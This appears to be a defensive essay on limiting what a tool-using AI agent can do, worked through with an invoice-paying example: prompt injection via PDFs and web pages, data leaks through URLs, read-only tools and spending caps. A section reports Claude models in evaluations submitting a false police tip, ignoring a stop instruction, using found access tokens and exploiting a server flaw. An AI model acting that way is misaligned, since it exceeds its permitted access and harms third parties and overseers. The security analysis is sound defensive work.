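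*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) grades constraints by how strongly the software enforces them. A "prompt-only" constraint is an instruction to the model, and nothing checks whether the model follows it. With a "code-checked" constraint, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one. The model can't break a "capability-bound" constraint because it lacks the means to do so. For example, a company that uses an agent to pay invoices could tell the agent never to choose an amount different from the invoice, have the software compare the two amounts, or give the agent no way to choose an amount.

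### Three ways to let the agent pay

The same agent could pay invoices through a shell, through a tool called pay(account, amount), or through pay(invoice_id), which looks up the payee and the amount in the company's records. In the table, the shell is assumed to have access to the bank login, and pay(account, amount) is assumed to accept any account.

| Design | Most that a hijacked agent can pay out | What must be modelled to show that no money reaches a fraudster |
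|---|---|---|
| Shell | Whatever the bank's online service permits | Every program and file on the machine, every server it can reach, and who controls any account |
| pay(account, amount) | $400,000, to anyone | Who controls any account the agent might name |
| pay(invoice_id) | Each recorded invoice once, or $239,000 in a normal month | How invoice records and supplier details come to exist and change, and who controls the suppliers' accounts |

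*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) considers an assistant that uses a shell to organise a user's files. With a shell, the assistant can in principle do every task the user might want. But any file it reads may contain instructions that make it run arbitrary code, and even without an attack it may delete files by accident. Restricting the assistant to a few commands gives only limited protection, because an injected instruction could still make it use ordinary commands for finding and moving files to put private documents on a public drive.

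Running the shell in a sandbox reduces what has to be modeled to verify the agent's safety. But the invoice agent's sandbox has to let payments through. If the shell can reach the bank with a valid login, the sandbox doesn't prevent improper payments, which are the most important risk.

The tool `pay(account, amount)` removes the other programs, files and servers from the model. The agent can't take out a loan or change a password, because it has no action that does either. But it still chooses the account and amount, which are what a fraudster wants to control. If a fraudster does control them, the agent is a confused deputy, the security term for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else.

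The company can add a precondition that the account must belong to one of the 40 approved suppliers. The result is the tool described in earlier sections, which allows 16 million possible payments. A hijacked agent could no longer pay a stranger, but it could still send a supplier $40,000 for a $4,000 invoice.

**pay(invoice_id).** In a month with 200 invoices, the agent has 200 possible payments, and each works only once. The contract for paying invoice *i* could be:

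- Precondition: the record of *i* exists, somebody has approved it, it is unpaid, its supplier is on the list, and its amount is no more than the balance.
- Postcondition: the software has sent one order, for the recorded amount, to the account listed for that supplier. It has marked *i* as paid and changed nothing else.

A hijacked agent can still pay invoices in a bad order, pay one that a person would have questioned, or pay none, but it can't change who gets paid or how much. "Every payment matches an approved invoice record" is now a boundary property, which the payment software can enforce without a model of the suppliers or the bank. Later sections cover proofs over typed actions like these and how much work each design lets the agent finish.

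### Who can create an invoice record

The third design makes the agent's choice of payment much safer by fixing the payee and amount in the records, so the agent can no longer set them. But anyone who can create or edit a record can still do so.

Suppose the company also wants the agent to read the PDFs and enter the invoices, so it adds a tool, create_invoice(account, amount), whose records count as approved. A hijacked agent can now create a record for the fraudster's account and pay it. If pay(invoice_id) also takes the account from the record instead of the supplier list, the two calls do what pay(account, amount) did. The proof that every payment matches a record is still valid, but the company can still lose $400,000.

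This arrangement breaks a condition set out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026). In the paper's system, each risky tool has a set of authorising facts, such as "the user has confirmed the recipient", and the agent can't see the tool until all of them hold. Only trusted sources, such as a confirmation step or a check by the system itself, may establish those facts, which rules out any step that copies or summarises outside text.

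On the paper's benchmark, this method eliminated the calls to risky tools that the injected instructions were meant to trigger. The defence failed when an injection was allowed to set an authorising fact itself. It also relies on effect exclusivity, here the assumption that the agent can call only the tools the system shows it. Once a tool has been authorised, the method doesn't prevent the agent from passing it bad arguments, which is a good reason to leave the amount out of the arguments.

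For the invoice agent, the authorising fact is "this invoice is approved". If a clerk establishes it by entering each invoice, the model has to include the clerk and everyone who might deceive the clerk. Alternatively, software could approve an invoice only if it matches a purchase order that the company issued before the invoice arrived. A hostile PDF can't create a purchase order, but a dishonest employee can, so the company would still have to trust the staff who issue them.

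### One general-purpose tool

Adding a narrow tool never reduces what an agent can do. An agent with pay(invoice_id) and a shell can still reach every state it could reach with the shell alone.

The damage an agent can do with the shell depends on what the shell shares with the rest of the system. Inside a virtual machine with no network, no bank login and no way to write to the records, the agent can use it for little besides calculation. Even a small connection can make it dangerous. For example, the company might keep its invoice records in a spreadsheet in the same folder as the PDFs, and let the agent use a shell to sort that folder. The agent could then edit an approved record and ask the payment tool to pay it. The limits on the tool's arguments would no longer restrict what the agent can pay, even though the tool itself hasn't changed.

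Many tools that don't look like a shell are still general-purpose. A browser logged in to the accounting system can do whatever the logged-in user can do, and a database tool that accepts any query may be able to rewrite the supplier list. To judge the interface, a reviewer has to list every tool and anything it can write that another tool reads.

### Tools that do more than their descriptions

That list is only as reliable as the descriptions of the tools, which may be vague or out of date. Most agents use tools that somebody else wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's server can also start behaving differently after the customer has approved it.

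*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a tool described as writing text to a file. The tool does this, but it also sends the size of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. It would still satisfy a contract whose postcondition is "the file contains the text", because that contract doesn't rule out other effects. The contract for pay(invoice_id) rules them out with the words "changed nothing else", which someone has to check against the code.

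The system that Adam and colleagues built at Brown University does part of this automatically. It analyses the tool's code without running it and lists every kind of effect the code could have, which they call a synopsis. For the file tool, the synopsis would show that the text can reach both the file system and the network.

The synopsis covers every effect the tool could have, so it tends to be too broad. It shows that the tool writes files but not which ones, because the agent chooses the path during the call. A policy such as "write only in the project folder" would therefore rule out the tool altogether. To avoid this, the tool's developer wraps each effect in its own small sandbox, which checks the actual path or server just before the effect happens.

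The developer might forget a wrapper, so the analysis runs again. It checks that every effect has one and that nothing in the tool can alter the limits the wrapper receives. When an agent wants to call the tool, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy and sends the limits for that call. A full system would also need proof that the server is running the same code that the program analysed.

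Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless version to allow and a harmful one to block. A fixed sandbox around the whole tool server made the right decision in three of the six cases, the same score as allowing everything. Code analysis alone got five right, and the combination got all six.

The test shows that the parts work together, but it is too small to show how often they would fail. The researchers replayed recorded sessions, planted the hidden statistics themselves and assumed that a correct policy was available for every request. Their analyser works on tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make effects easier to trace. They expect more false alarms for tools written in Python and JavaScript, as many are.

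The analysis also covers only the tool's own code. If pay(invoice_id) calls the bank's web service, the synopsis can show that the tool contacts the bank, but not what the bank does next. The design protects against careless developers but doesn't address tampering with the server's operating system or compiled programs.

### Fixing the possible actions in advance

The invoice agent still has to extract information from documents that outsiders wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to do this with reliable safety guarantees, so they ask what a more limited agent could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns, most of which fix the agent's possible actions before it reads any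 untrusted text.

The strictest design is the **action selector**, in which the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. If an employee types "pay what's due on Friday", the model picks the matching action. A malicious PDF can't influence the model because the model never reads PDFs, but it also can't do tasks that require reading them.

With **plan-then-execute**, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads the data. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the user asks the agent to "send today's schedule to my boss". The plan fixes the two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email, and the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

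How much a fixed plan protects depends on the tools it uses. If the plan is "read the invoice, then pay(account, amount)", a hostile invoice can control both the account and the amount. If the second step is instead pay(invoice_id), the invoice can at most cause the agent to pay a different approved invoice.

**Map-reduce** gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and can return only a restricted answer. In the paper's example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can't affect how the agent treats the others. The malicious file could still be wrongly included, but its sender could also have got a file included by sending a real invoice.

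The **dual LLM** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. Ordinary software fills in the values when the tool is called.

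In **code-then-execute**, the model writes a whole program using such variables before any untrusted data arrives. Christodorescu and colleagues note that standard techniques can then trace how data would move through the program, if the tools it calls have clear meanings.

These last two patterns protect the choice of action better than the values passed to it. If the quarantined model reads an account number from a forged invoice, the variable holds the fraudster's account number, and the privileged model will pass it to pay(account, amount) without reading it. The sixth pattern, **context minimisation**, deletes the user's request from the model's context once it is no longer needed, so that hostile text in the request can't affect later steps.

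A quarantined model's answers have to be very restricted to keep out injected instructions. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having such a model convert outside documentation into a strict format, in which function names might be limited to 30 characters. Willison (2025) welcomed the paper's patterns in a blog post of the same title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, but doubted this limit because 30 characters may be enough for a short instruction. A number between 1 and 6,000 leaves far less room for an instruction, although the number can still be wrong.

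The invoice agent could combine these ideas. A quarantined model reads each PDF and returns only a purchase order number and an amount. Ordinary software finds the order, checks that the amount matches, takes the account from the supplier list and creates the record. A second model, which never receives the PDF, decides when to call pay(invoice_id). Hidden white text with instructions to send the balance to a new account would have no effect, because the quarantined model's answer has no field for an account number. But a forged invoice with a genuine order number and the right amount could still get a supplier paid before it has delivered anything.

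## Read-only permissions

Every design so far lets the agent pay someone. Read-only access would instead let it see records but not change them. The company could give the agent only two look-ups, get_invoice(invoice_id) and find_supplier(name), and leave payments to the clerk. The agent would compare each incoming invoice with the records and send the clerk a list of invoices to pay.

Each state *s* of the transition system consists of the company's records *r* and everything else. An action *a* is read-only for the records if, for every *s*, all the states in E(s, a) have the same *r* as *s*. If all the agent's actions are read-only for the records, no sequence of them can alter an account number, an amount or the supplier list, even after a successful prompt injection. The clerk can still edit the records between the agent's actions.

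The condition doesn't cover the rest of the state, which a read-only agent can still affect. The agent might disclose what it has read. A fraudster who learns that the company will pay a supplier $4,000 on Friday, and into which account, can write a much more convincing request to change the bank details. The agent can also give bad advice. If hidden text in a PDF makes it list a forged invoice as genuine, and the clerk trusts the list and pays the invoice, the company loses as much as if the agent had paid it. A look-up may also have side effects on the machine that answers it. Engineers can find and remove these effects in the company's own database, but usually not on the web.

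### Reading a web page is an action

Suppose the company also lets the agent visit suppliers' websites to check that they look genuine. To fetch a page, the agent's software sends a request to someone else's server. In HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, each request names a method. GET is used to fetch a page, and POST is used to send data such as a completed form. The HTTP standard classes GET as "safe". Safe methods are "essentially read-only", according to the definition quoted by the software consultancy thoughtbot, because the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server.

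HTTP's definition of a safe request covers only what the client asks for, and the server may do more. The standard's examples include a server that logs every request and crashes when the log fills up, and a click on an advertisement that charges the advertiser. Connected's *Safe Methods*, which reproduces an early version of the standard, acknowledges that nobody can ensure that a GET request has no side effects.

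Requests meant only to read data can also change it, as happened in 2005 with Google's Web Accelerator, which loaded links in advance to speed up browsing. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) reported that the software also loaded links inside password-protected applications, which could amount to clicking every "delete this" link, and that it bypassed the confirmation pop-up. The accelerator only requested pages. The fault lay with applications that deleted things in response to GET requests, which the HTTP standard said they "should not" do.

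A proxy that lets through only GET requests doesn't make an agent read-only. It also blocks some harmless requests, because many services accept searches by POST. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, 2026) points out that one can't readily tell that such a request is only a search without knowing the particular server. The new QUERY method marks these requests as searches, which a proxy could check, although a badly built server could still change something in response.

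Requests also carry information out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a server receives the full address of the requested page, and that websites commonly log it. If an attacker gets an agent to request an address with private data in it, the attacker can read the data in the log. The user may not notice, because software can make the request in the background to load an image or preview a link.

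A network allowlist helps, but OpenAI says it isn't enough, because a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks the exact address, and the agent may fetch it automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

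Anthropic also lets Claude fetch only web addresses that the user has provided or that earlier searches and fetches have returned, according to its developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*. Willison considers this the tool's most protective rule because it stops Claude from composing its own addresses, and common attacks depend on getting a model to write private data into an address.

Anthropic still warns that some risk remains and suggests limiting the number of requests, restricting the domains or disabling the tool. Willison (July 2026) reported in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that a researcher had made the Claude chat product reveal a user's name, home city and employer through its choice of links. Anthropic has since closed this gap, but it shows that an agent can disclose information without composing an address. A later section covers such covert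 signals.

These checks are meant to prevent disclosure. OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself. A public URL can still cause a change on the server whenever anyone requests it.

### Which access to remove first

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison considers restricting outside communication by far the easiest way to do this without making the system much less useful.

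For example, the invoice agent has to read both the company's private records and documents that outsiders wrote. But if the company doesn't need the website checks, the agent can do the whole job without contacting any outside server.

Willison distrusts the alternative, software that tries to recognise attacks. Vendors may advertise that their product catches 95% of attacks, but he calls that a failing grade in web security. If a fraudster sends 20 different attacks and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent with no outbound channel can't send the data out, no matter how many attacks change what it tries to do.

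The argument applies to data theft but not to bad advice or misuse of a payment tool. A hijacked agent can pay the wrong invoice without disclosing any data. The outbound channel is also harder to remove from an agent that must research suppliers online or write to them.

Removing the agent's web tools may not be enough to cut the channel, because some chat programs fetch a preview of every link that appears in a message. Willison (2024) described how a chatbot could leak private data this way, by posting a link whose address contains the data. If the invoice agent reports to the clerk through such a program, the preview feature is part of its outbound channel. Slack, for example, lets an app turn previews off for the messages it posts.

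### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, is built around the same idea. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and extended it to personal accounts in June. It is meant for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams, who are willing to lose some features.

The table lists the settings described in OpenAI's help article *Lockdown Mode* and what someone still has to model under each one. Canvas is ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

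| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What still has to be modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only | The cache, which may contain hostile text |
| Images from the web | Off | Nothing |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Nothing |
| Network access for Canvas code | Off | Nothing |
| Files | No downloads, but users can still upload | Uploaded files, which may contain hostile text |
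| Apps in a managed workspace | As the administrator sets them | Each permitted app, who runs it and who can see what it writes |
| Memory and shared conversations | Unchanged | What ChatGPT has stored, and whoever receives a shared conversation |
| Codex network access | Unchanged | Every server that Codex can reach |

When ChatGPT reads a cached page, which is a stored copy, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the site's owner receives nothing and the site cannot act on a request. A verifier can allow the cache to contain any text, including prompt injections, and the boundary property "browsing sends nothing outside" still holds. The environment model can therefore leave out the millions of outside servers.

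For this to work, a request for a page that isn't in the cache has to fail. If it triggered a live fetch, the model would have to include the outside server again. It would also have to include the server if the system recorded the missing address and fetched the page an hour later, so the process that fills the cache must not depend on what users ask for. A crawler with no access to conversations, like the one behind OpenAI's link check, meets that condition.

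The disadvantage of a cache is that its pages may be out of date or missing. If the invoice agent checked a company register through a cache, it might find a supplier listed as active a month after the supplier had closed.

By default, OpenAI says, ChatGPT tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. Lockdown Mode instead switches off the capability that would allow the transfer. OpenAI disables some features completely because it can't give strong deterministic guarantees about them, meaning guarantees that don't depend on how a model behaves.

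Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praises this because a clever attack can subvert an AI system that judges whether requests are safe. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users from a determined data thief. That seems fair, since OpenAI offers the setting to people who need stricter protection than the default.

OpenAI warns that data might still be stolen in Lockdown Mode through permitted apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The setting also doesn't stop prompt injection, so an instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

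The apps matter most for a company, because Lockdown Mode doesn't disable them automatically in a managed workspace. OpenAI's advice to administrators puts any action in an untrusted app, including reading, in its highest risk group, along with write actions in trusted apps when the administrator can't be sure who will see the result. Reading from a trusted app is a medium risk, because the agent may pick up sensitive data there and disclose it by another route. The risk of reading therefore depends on who runs the app and what else the agent can do.

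### Live websites in Anthropic's evaluations

An agent with live web access can cause problems even when nobody is attacking it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on how its Claude models behaved on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, in which a supposed witness recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying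 to deceive anyone.

The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's instructions, a list of prohibitions that covered logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms in general. Even an explicit prohibition might not have worked. In another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, and it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A tool that couldn't submit forms would have prevented the submissions in both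 cases, unless the site accepted forms as ordinary page requests.

A third case involved an unreleased research model and a practice copy of a government form. The copy sometimes failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model ended up submitting the real form. The copy protected the agency only while it was loaded, because the model could still reach the real site.

Other cases began with reading. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's map sends to every visitor's browser. It used them to query the map's server directly for public data that normally costs money. Claude Mythos Preview, while using a university's analysis tool, read the code of a script on the server, found a flaw and used it to run commands there. Permission to read a file can thus let an agent do much more than read, if the file contains a password or reveals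 a weakness and the agent can reach the affected system.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The company had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. It has now extended the cutoff to all internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such actions. It has also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

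ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and much less severe than that of the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools, they stopped every reported case. This is only modest evidence that they would stop the next one, because Anthropic already knew what these cases looked like. The suspension doesn't depend on recognising a bad action, so it also covers cases nobody has thought of.

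### Testing a permission called "read-only"

These checks use the invoice agent's two look-ups. Engineers should run them on a test copy of the company's systems.

1. Find out what enforces the permission. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only, and software should assume that an unlabelled tool can write. But the label is only a hint, and the programmers' reference, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns against relying on labels from untrusted servers. Take the database login that get_invoice uses and try to change an invoice amount with it. The database should refuse.

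2. Compare the records before and after each look-up, using ordinary, missing and malformed values. A new line in the access log is probably acceptable. It isn't acceptable for get_invoice to mark an invoice as "reviewed" if other software treats reviewed invoices as approved, or for find_supplier to create a draft record when it finds no match. This test can reveal effects, but it can't rule them out for values that nobody tried. A login without write permission can rule out changes to the database for every value.

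3. Record the network traffic during each look-up. If find_supplier passes the name to an outside credit agency, the agency learns whom the company may be about to pay, and it may charge for every search. Either remove that connection or include the agency in the environment model.

4. Narrow what the agent can send. An invoice number leaves little room for private data, but find_supplier(name) accepts any text, which may end up in logs that other people read. The agent could choose from the 40 supplier numbers instead.

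5. Inspect what comes back. The agent doesn't need a supplier's full account number to recommend a payment, and it should never receive a password or an access token. Treat the descriptions in invoice records as untrusted, because outsiders wrote them.

6. Make the look-ups fail. Shut down the database that get_invoice reads and check that the agent gets an error. The tool mustn't switch to the live accounting system or to a login with more rights.

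7. Follow the answer to the clerk's screen. Put a harmless link and image in a test invoice, both pointing to a server the company controls, and have the agent quote them in its report. If that server receives a request before the clerk clicks anything, the display software is part of the agent's action interface.

8. Repeat the checks whenever anyone changes the tools, the login's permissions or the software that displays the results. A new "mark as read" feature in the accounting system could turn get_invoice into a write action without any change to the agent.

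## Transaction limits and time limits

A read-only agent can't pay anyone, so the clerk has to make all 200 payments. The company could instead let the agent keep its payment tool and limit how much money it can send. Suppose the payment software blocks any payment that is above $2,000 or would take the day's total above $10,000, unless a person approves it. The 30 larger invoices then go to a person. The 170 smaller ones come to about $5,700 on an average working day, which leaves room under the daily limit.

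With the limit, the company only has to prove that at most $10,000 a day reaches a fraudster without a person's approval, rather than that no money does. The environment model therefore no longer has to describe the clerk, the supplier list or the owners of the accounts. It can treat every supplier as a fraudster, because fraudsters can't receive more than the agent sends. This very coarse model is enough, provided that effect exclusivity holds and the software keeps the total correctly, which the proof about the interface has to show.

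The figures below assume the tool pay(account, amount) with no list of approved accounts.

### Kinds of limit

A **per-payment limit** doesn't protect the account on its own. If an agent can pay up to $2,000 at a time, with no limit on the number of payments, it can empty the $400,000 account with 200 payments, which software can send in minutes. The limit is still useful against accidents, such as paying $70,000 for a $700 bill.

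A per-period limit caps the total an agent can pay in a day or a month. The software adds up what the agent has already paid in that period and refuses any payment that would exceed the cap.

A **per-payee limit** might be $5,000 a month, since the smaller invoices total about $3,000 per supplier in an average month. One dishonest supplier could then take $5,000 a month, and all 40 together could take $200,000. The limit adds little if the tool accepts any account, because a fraudster can supply more account numbers.

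**Number of calls.** A limit on the number of calls also works for actions that involve no money. If an agent can call get_invoice only 20 times a day, a hijacked agent can read at most 20 invoice records a day. For payments, a limit of 15 calls a day and $2,000 per call caps the daily total at $30,000.

### Losses before anyone notices

Under a daily cap, the loss can grow every day until someone stops the agent. If someone stops it 72 hours after the first fraudulent payment, the possible loss depends on how the software defines a day.

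With a rolling cap, the payments in any 24-hour window total at most $10,000. Seventy-two hours divide into three such windows, so the loss is at most $30,000. In general, if the cap is *C* for every window of length *W* and someone stops the agent after time *T*, the loss is at most ⌈*T*/*W*⌉ × *C*, where the brackets mean rounding up to the nearest whole number.

With a calendar-day cap, the total resets to zero at midnight. If the fraud starts at noon on Monday and ends at noon on Thursday, it spans four dates, and the agent can spend $10,000 on each, for a loss of up to $40,000. A calendar cap can always allow one more day's limit than a rolling cap, and it lets the agent send $20,000 within two minutes, half just before midnight and half just after.

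| Time until someone stops the agent | $2,000 per payment only | Also $10,000 per rolling 24 hours | Also $10,000 per calendar day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $400,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 24 hours | $400,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 72 hours | $400,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 7 days | $400,000 | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Never | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The 72-hour figure assumes that people will stop a fraud within that time, and someone has to justify that assumption. A fraud that starts at 6 p.m. on the Friday of a long weekend may run until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. That period spans 87 hours and five calendar dates, so the possible loss rises to $40,000 with the rolling cap and $50,000 with the calendar cap. If the software also refuses payments on weekends and holidays, the agent can pay only on Friday and Tuesday, and the loss is at most $20,000 with either cap.

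### Splitting and aggregation

A person should review a $6,000 invoice, but the agent could pay it without review in three payments of $2,000. The daily total counts all three, so the loss is still limited. To ensure that a person reviews the invoice, the software can add up all payments for the same invoice before comparing the sum with the $2,000 threshold. This requires every payment to name an invoice, which is another reason to prefer pay(invoice_id).

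Caps on separate agents add up. If the company runs five agents, each with a rolling daily cap of $10,000, it can lose $50,000 in a day and $150,000 in 72 hours. With calendar-day caps, it can lose $200,000 in 72 hours. The company should plan for the full sum because a fraudster can send the same hostile invoice to all five agents. A single rolling daily cap of $10,000 on the shared account limits the 72-hour loss to $30,000, but one hijacked agent could then use up the allowance and stop the other four from paying anyone.

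Surapani and colleagues name aggregation bounds, which limit the combined effect of individually permitted actions, as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

A single agent can cause the same problem if it can give itself another allowance. *Issuing for agents*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, explains that an agent with the right access can create both cards and cardholders. A limit on a cardholder covers all of that cardholder's cards, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, but this doesn't help if the agent can create a second cardholder. The bank-card service Mercury Spend avoids this because a person creates each agent's card and the agent can't raise its own limit, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports.

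Changing a limit can also reset the count by accident. On the financial platform Dakota, customers used to change an agent's limit by cancelling the old authorisation and creating a new one, which gave the agent a fresh budget. According to Dakota's documentation, the running total now carries over. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left. Under the old method, it would have had $20,000.

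Payments sent at the same moment can also exceed a limit. Suppose the agent has spent $9,000 today and sends two payments of $1,000 together. If the software checks both before recording either, both pass, and the total becomes $11,000. The software therefore has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Dakota warns that, for this reason, its report of the remaining budget is only advisory. It also refuses a payment when it lacks the data to check the limit.

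### Deployment for a fixed time

The $30,000 bound relied on someone noticing the fraud. If a time limit also ends the agent's authority to pay after five days unless someone renews it, the rolling cap keeps the loss to at most $50,000 even if nobody notices.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying an AI system for a fixed time and then verifying it again, because an environment model becomes less reliable as the world changes. They add that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, so one should assume conditions will shift.

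A shorter term doesn't help much unless the company properly repeats the verification before renewing it. With the earlier one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each payment, confidence is about 95% for a term of 50 payments, but over four automatically renewed terms it falls to the same 82% as for a whole month. The company gains only if it uses each break between terms to correct the model, for example by checking how many suppliers the clerk added, whether any tool has changed and whether each payment had a result the model allowed.

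Designers also need to plan for the end of an agent's term. If the agent stops after sending a payment but before the software marks the invoice as paid, its successor may pay again. The time limit covers only the agent's own actions, so an order it has scheduled for next week will still go out unless the software cancels it.

### What a money limit misses

An agent that pays nobody stays within every spending cap. Suppliers may then charge late fees or stop delivering, and the loss can be much larger than the unpaid bills. An attacker can even use the cap to delay payments. If the cap is $10,000 a day, five fraudulent payments of $2,000 at nine in the morning use it up, and genuine invoices have to wait for a person to approve them or for the next day.

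Small payments can also have large consequences. In some legal systems, paying part of a disputed debt counts as acknowledging it and restarts the period in which the creditor can sue, so a $1 payment towards an old $50,000 claim could cost the company far more than $1. An agent that buys things could sign up for a $10 trial that turns into a year-long contract, with later charges that never pass through its payment tool.

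A cap on payments limits harm only when the harm is roughly proportional to the amount paid, as it is when an agent pays a thief. In other cases, the company needs to specify what the harm depends on and limit that, or prevent the agent from taking the action at all.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

The figures so far count every dollar paid as lost, although the company may get some of it back. With a Stripe card, a business has 110 days after a transaction clears to submit a dispute. But winning the dispute depends on other people, so a proof that relied on it would need a model of how they behave. Counting the whole payment as lost is sound without such a model.

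The company can make payments reversible on its own by holding each order for 24 hours before sending it. If someone discovers the fraud after 72 hours and cancels everything in the queue, only orders from the first 48 hours have gone out, so the rolling cap limits the loss to $20,000 instead of $30,000. A fraud discovered within 24 hours costs nothing. The hold also means that every supplier gets paid a day later.

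Many actions can't be undone. Once the agent has sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger, for example, the company can't take them back. Limits suit actions whose harm the company could tolerate a few times, but even a limit of one a day doesn't protect against an action that would be disastrous the first time.

### Limits in current payment systems

Since 2025, card networks and AI companies have published methods for agents to pay within limits that someone other than the agent checks. These methods are mostly for shopping, so a company would have to adapt them to supplier invoices, but they show how designers handle the problems above.

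Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, has the most detailed set of limits. A user who won't be present for a purchase signs an "open mandate", a digital document that states the limits. The agent later adds a "closed mandate" for a particular purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires the company that supplies the payment credential to use deterministic code to check the purchase against every limit before releasing the credential.

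AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, which include a range for the amount, a list of allowed payees, a range of dates, a number of uses and a total budget. To enforce the budget, the checker has to keep a record of every earlier payment under the same mandate. The budget covers the mandate's whole life, and the standard vocabulary has no daily budget. The invoice company could sign a new $10,000 mandate each morning that expires at midnight, but this would only cap spending per calendar day. Because 72 hours can include parts of four calendar days, the company could lose $40,000 in that time if it kept signing.

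The specification is also unclear about currency units. It defines the amount range in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, and it doesn't specify whether the budget is in dollars or cents. If one company's software writes a $10,000 budget as 1,000,000 cents and another's reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $1 million.

AP2 forbids an agent to present a mandate again until the previous attempt has been rejected, so that it can't use one mandate for several purchases. A hijacked agent could ignore that rule, so the protection has to come from a checker that recognises the reused mandate. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour and allows up to $200 at one shop.

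Mastercard announced a related format, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, wrote that Mastercard had developed it with Google, in line with AP2, and would build it into its Agent Pay programme. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), distinguishes limits that software can enforce from descriptions that only inform. If a user asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, software can check the price and the shop, but any brand or size in the mandate is only information. Mandates for agents acting alone last between 24 hours and 30 days, and 30 days is a long time for fraud to go unnoticed if the mandate has no total budget.

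Visa says its Intelligent Commerce programme combines card-network controls with purchase instructions that the consumer approves. Bank of America's developer documentation for the programme lists, for each mandate, an amount above which to decline and an end time. The user may state the spending limit in ordinary language, as in a sample request from Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) to buy school supplies for under $100 in total. If the agent converts that request into the amount sent to the network, the user should check it, because the network can enforce only the amount it receives.

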